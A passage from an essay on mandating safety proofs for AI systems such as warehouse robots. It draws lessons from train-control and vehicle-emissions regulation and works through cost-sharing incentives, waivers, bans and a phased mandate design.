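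The railroads missed the 2015 deadline. Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the technology was running on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it, and that it had certified every system.

AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reports that the law applies to 41 railroads. Their trains use one another's tracks, so each railroad's equipment had to work with the others', and no railroad could finish the job alone. Suppliers caused delays even in the final year. The MTA, which runs two of New York's commuter railroads, reported that system software had arrived late.

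The law succeeded five years late, but it achieved much more than decades of recommendations had. However, it required less invention than the car limits did, because engineers already knew how to stop a train automatically. Proving passive safety for warehouse robots would be a similar task, while proving a household robot harmless would be more like meeting the demand for cellulosic fuel.

### What the successful rules had in common

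Researchers have studied many such rules. Hart's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) draws from this research twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, though none guarantees it. Several would be hard for a proof mandate to meet.

Regulators do best when they set a measurable result and let companies decide how to reach it. A laboratory can measure grams of carbon monoxide per mile for any make of car and compare the results. Proofs would be comparable only if the regulator fixed the specification and the important assumptions, such as V, for every company.

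Companies also need to see a promising line of research. Under the National Research Council's definition, a standard is technology-forcing only if somebody has already shown, at least in an experiment or pilot project, that the technology can work. Hart's example of overreach is California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule. Carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price, so they spent a decade lobbying and suing, and the state had to scale the rule back. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals had an easier task, because they could see a way to develop replacements that would work in existing air conditioners. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a verified gatekeeper or braking controller that developers could add to an existing machine.

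The penalty has to be believable too. In theory, the EPA could have shut down the American car industry in 1975. Leventhal wrote that it would undoubtedly never do so, since about one in seven American jobs depended on cars. A regulator would have the same difficulty threatening to shut down an AI system that hospitals and banks already relied on. It could more credibly refuse to approve a product that nobody depended on yet.

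Public research can help when companies would otherwise wait to copy their competitors. When power stations had to remove sulphur from their smoke, the EPA helped pay for three pilot plants that tested competing designs. Hart says this programme played a vital role in bringing the cost far below the industry's prediction.

### Ten firms and one model

The effect of a proof mandate depends heavily on what firms expect the regulator to do. Suppose a mandate covers products from ten firms that all need the same world model. The model would cost £20 million, each firm's own proof would cost another £1 million, and deployment would be worth £5 million to each firm.

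No firm would build the model alone, because it would spend £21 million to gain £5 million. If all ten split the cost of the model, each pays £2 million towards it and £1 million for its own proof. Each then spends £3 million to gain £5 million, so all ten would join.

Now suppose the regulator may waive the requirement for firms without a proof, and each firm puts the probability of this at p. A firm that gets a waiver can deploy anyway, so a proof helps only if the regulator would have refused a waiver. The expected gain from a proof is therefore (1 − p) × £5 million, which is less than the £3 million cost when p exceeds 40%.

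| Chance of a waiver | Expected gain from a proof | Gain after paying £3 million | Fewest firms that could share without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £5 million | £2 million | 5 |
| 20% | £4 million | £1 million | 7 |
| 40% | £3 million | nothing | 10 |
| 60% | £2 million | a loss of £1 million | 20 |

The last column shows how fragile the arrangement is. At 20%, seven firms can still pay for the model, but if four of the ten drop out, the remaining six lose money.

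The firms' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If they all expect a waiver, nobody builds the model, the deadline arrives with no approved products, and the regulator comes under enormous pressure to grant one. If they all expect a refusal, they build the model and nobody needs a waiver. AI developers may be inclined to expect leniency, since the EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

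In 1972 an EPA official, George Allen, argued for refusing the carmakers' request because the agency could later correct a mistaken refusal by relaxing the limits, but could do little about an unnecessary suspension. That makes sense for a single decision, but Leventhal saw that it could hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If the EPA relaxed the limits late to suit the slowest company, Ford would already have equipped its factories for cleaner cars that drove worse. In the example, a firm that had paid for its proof would make £2 million while rivals with a free waiver made £5 million, so it would probably not go first again.

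A regulator could largely remove this problem by charging for waivers. If a waiver cost £3 million, a firm that got one would make £2 million, the same as a firm that shared the model, and a firm that was refused one would make nothing. Waiting would then never be the better choice, whatever p is. The fees could go towards building the model.

### When the mandate becomes a ban

If nobody builds the model and the regulator refuses every waiver, the mandate acts as a ban. Some people would consider that the right result for dangerous systems, and Russell's "so be it" implies that he would too.

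The case for this view depends on who bears the risk. Suppose a deployment worth £5 million has a one in 100,000 chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £10 million, twice the benefit, and most of it would fall on people who had no say in the decision. A developer who cannot show that the chance is smaller has not given those people a reason to accept the risk. On this argument, the lack of a proof is informative because it means nobody understands the system well enough to rule out the disaster. A ban also gives the developer a strong reason to fund the missing research.

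The main objection to a proof mandate is that it can ban the wrong systems. How hard it is to prove something about a product depends more on how hard its surroundings are to model than on how dangerous it is. Nobody could prove that a program for practising a foreign language never upsets anyone, because the people who use it vary too much. A program that controls a chemical process might be far more dangerous but much easier to model, so a general mandate would block the language program first.

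People may also keep using something worse. Leventhal worried that if drivers disliked the 1975 cars or found them too expensive, they would keep their old ones, and total pollution might rise. A mandate that applied only to new AI systems could similarly prolong the use of older systems that have no safety proofs. Companies might also move abroad, although Hart reports that this happens less often than one might expect. Multinational firms often prefer to design for the strictest market because they expect other countries to catch up.

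Supporters of a ban can meet most of these objections by narrowing it. A legislature could identify dangerous systems by their capabilities, then accept a proof as one way for a developer to get permission. The ban would then rest on an argument about danger, and the language program would be unaffected. This design seems better, but it requires a workable definition of a dangerous capability, and it would not satisfy critics who think good tests should also be enough.

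### Proofs that say too little

If a law requires a proof but lets developers choose what to prove, a developer can choose something easy that does little for safety. It could prove that its household robot's software never divides by zero, or that the robot never touches anyone as long as everyone stays in another room. A proof checker would accept both proofs. The regulator could then report that every robot on the market came with a proof, even though the number of injuries had stayed the same.

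Under emissions rules, Volkswagen went further and wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing a test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test was over. Hart counts this as innovation too, of a kind that weak enforcement encourages. A proof would make that trick harder, but the developer could still hide a convenient exception among the proof's assumptions.

A specification can also be too narrow even when nobody acts in bad faith. According to the White House (1975), hearings had established by June 1975 that the new catalytic converters produced sulphuric acid. The limits covered carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, so a car could meet them while emitting sulphuric acid, which nobody had thought to limit.

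American regulators now test cars both before sale and after people have driven them. Manufacturers must also test used cars at low, medium and high mileage. If a model fails, regulators can order a recall at the maker's expense. Under a proof mandate, inspectors could similarly visit a sample of warehouses each year and measure how fast people move. If people regularly exceeded the speed V assumed in the proof, the maker would have to slow its robots down.

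### Who can afford to comply

A large company might build the model alone. Suppose one firm has ten products that need it, each worth £5 million. It would spend £20 million on the model and £10 million on proofs, and still make a £20 million profit. The mandate would have created a world model and a user for it, but the firm would have a strong reason to keep the model private, since a newcomer with one product would have to spend £21 million on its own model and proof to earn £5 million.

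This worry came up when the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked for comments on holding AI developers to account. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) says that developers should have to prove their claims, but that compulsory certification of every AI system is impractical. OpenAI told the agency that it supported licences for the most capable future models. Engine, a group that represents startups, warned of a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Both positions match the commenters' commercial interests, though either could still be right.

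Many studies in Hart's review also find that regulation favours large firms, because compliance takes specialised skills. But regulation can create openings for specialists too. Hart credits the catalytic converter to Johnson Matthey, a new supplier to the car industry, rather than to the big carmakers. If a regulator let independent companies sell approved world models, a small robot maker could buy access to one. In the example, a modelling company that charged each of the ten firms £2.5 million would earn £5 million more than the model cost, and each firm would still be £1.5 million better off.

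### Rules that let supply catch up

A regulator could start by requiring proof about a single component. Nobody can prove that a household robot is harmless, but engineers might plausibly prove that its arm never presses on anything with more than a set force. Such a rule works best when the component directly controls the harm. To create a need for world models, the regulator has to choose components that act on the physical world. It should also make clear that the proof doesn't cover the whole robot, which could still cause a fire by leaving a pan on the stove.

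Another approach is to grade the evidence and attach a privilege to each grade. A warehouse robot without a proof might be limited to walking pace, while a robot with one might be allowed to go faster. Experience with the Common Criteria suggests that companies will settle for a lower grade unless a higher one brings them something they want, and extra speed is worth money to a warehouse. Regulators should not simply demand the best available evidence. Hart found that rules requiring the best available pollution controls could spread the current technology while giving firms little reason to improve on it.

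If the government paid the whole £20 million shared cost in the example, each firm would need to pay only £1 million for its own proof, and would find that worthwhile unless it put the chance of a waiver above 80%. If the government paid half, the threshold would be 60%. Public funding can therefore make a mandate much less dependent on firms believing that the government will enforce it. The government would still have to pay for updates, and it might fund a model that nobody wants if it chooses what to model without asking developers and inspectors.

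Firms may also fear that an assessor will reject the model after they have paid for it. This has the same effect as the chance of a waiver. If no waivers are available but each firm sees a 50% chance of rejection, a share costing £3 million brings an expected gain of only £2.5 million. The US Food and Drug Administration's Medical Device Development Tools scheme reduces this kind of risk. The agency evaluates a tool for a stated use, and device makers can then rely on it for that use without justifying it again. The scheme is voluntary and covers computer models as well as questionnaires and laboratory tests.

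An AI regulator could approve a model of warehouse pedestrians in the same way, with stated limits on the type of site and the age of the people there. Small firms would benefit most, since they can least afford to persuade an assessor from scratch. But an error in an approved model would affect every product that relied on it, so the regulator would need a way to withdraw approval quickly.

Finally, a law could delay the duty until somebody shows that compliance is possible, as *Affirmative safety* suggests for AI that is safe by design. Such AI may well take more time or resources to build than ordinary AI, and if so, companies would be unlikely to adopt it without a rule. Delaying the duty avoids an accidental ban, but it can reward companies for failing to find a way to comply. Los Angeles had a very similar arrangement in the 1950s, when no rule could apply until an emissions-control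 device was on the market, and for years the carmakers did not supply one. Europe was able to wait for proven emissions controls because the United States was already forcing their development.

The trigger would therefore have to be something the regulated companies could not withhold. A public laboratory or an independent supplier could provide the demonstration. An expert body with no stake in the outcome could judge it, much as the National Academy of Sciences studied the feasibility of the 1975 limits. The law could also reward the first company to comply, for example by letting it sell a year before its competitors.

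These designs can be combined into a phased mandate. For warehouse robots it might look like this:

| Phase | What the regulator does | What robot makers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | pays for a shared model of pedestrians, approves it and publishes the specification | nothing yet, but robots with a proof may drive faster |
| Limited start, once an independent laboratory has shown a full proof on a working robot | checks the first proofs and measures walking speeds on site | prove passive safety for one new model each |
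| General duty, on a fixed date after that | charges for waivers and spends the money on the model | prove passive safety for every new model |

The limited start draws on Ruckelshaus's decision on California. Each maker would learn to produce a proof, and the regulator would learn to judge one, before a mistake could hold up the whole industry. The fixed date matters because firms deciding whether to share the cost of their proofs need to believe that the general duty will take effect. A household robot would stay in the preparation phase longer, perhaps indefinitely, because the laboratory would first need a model of a home.
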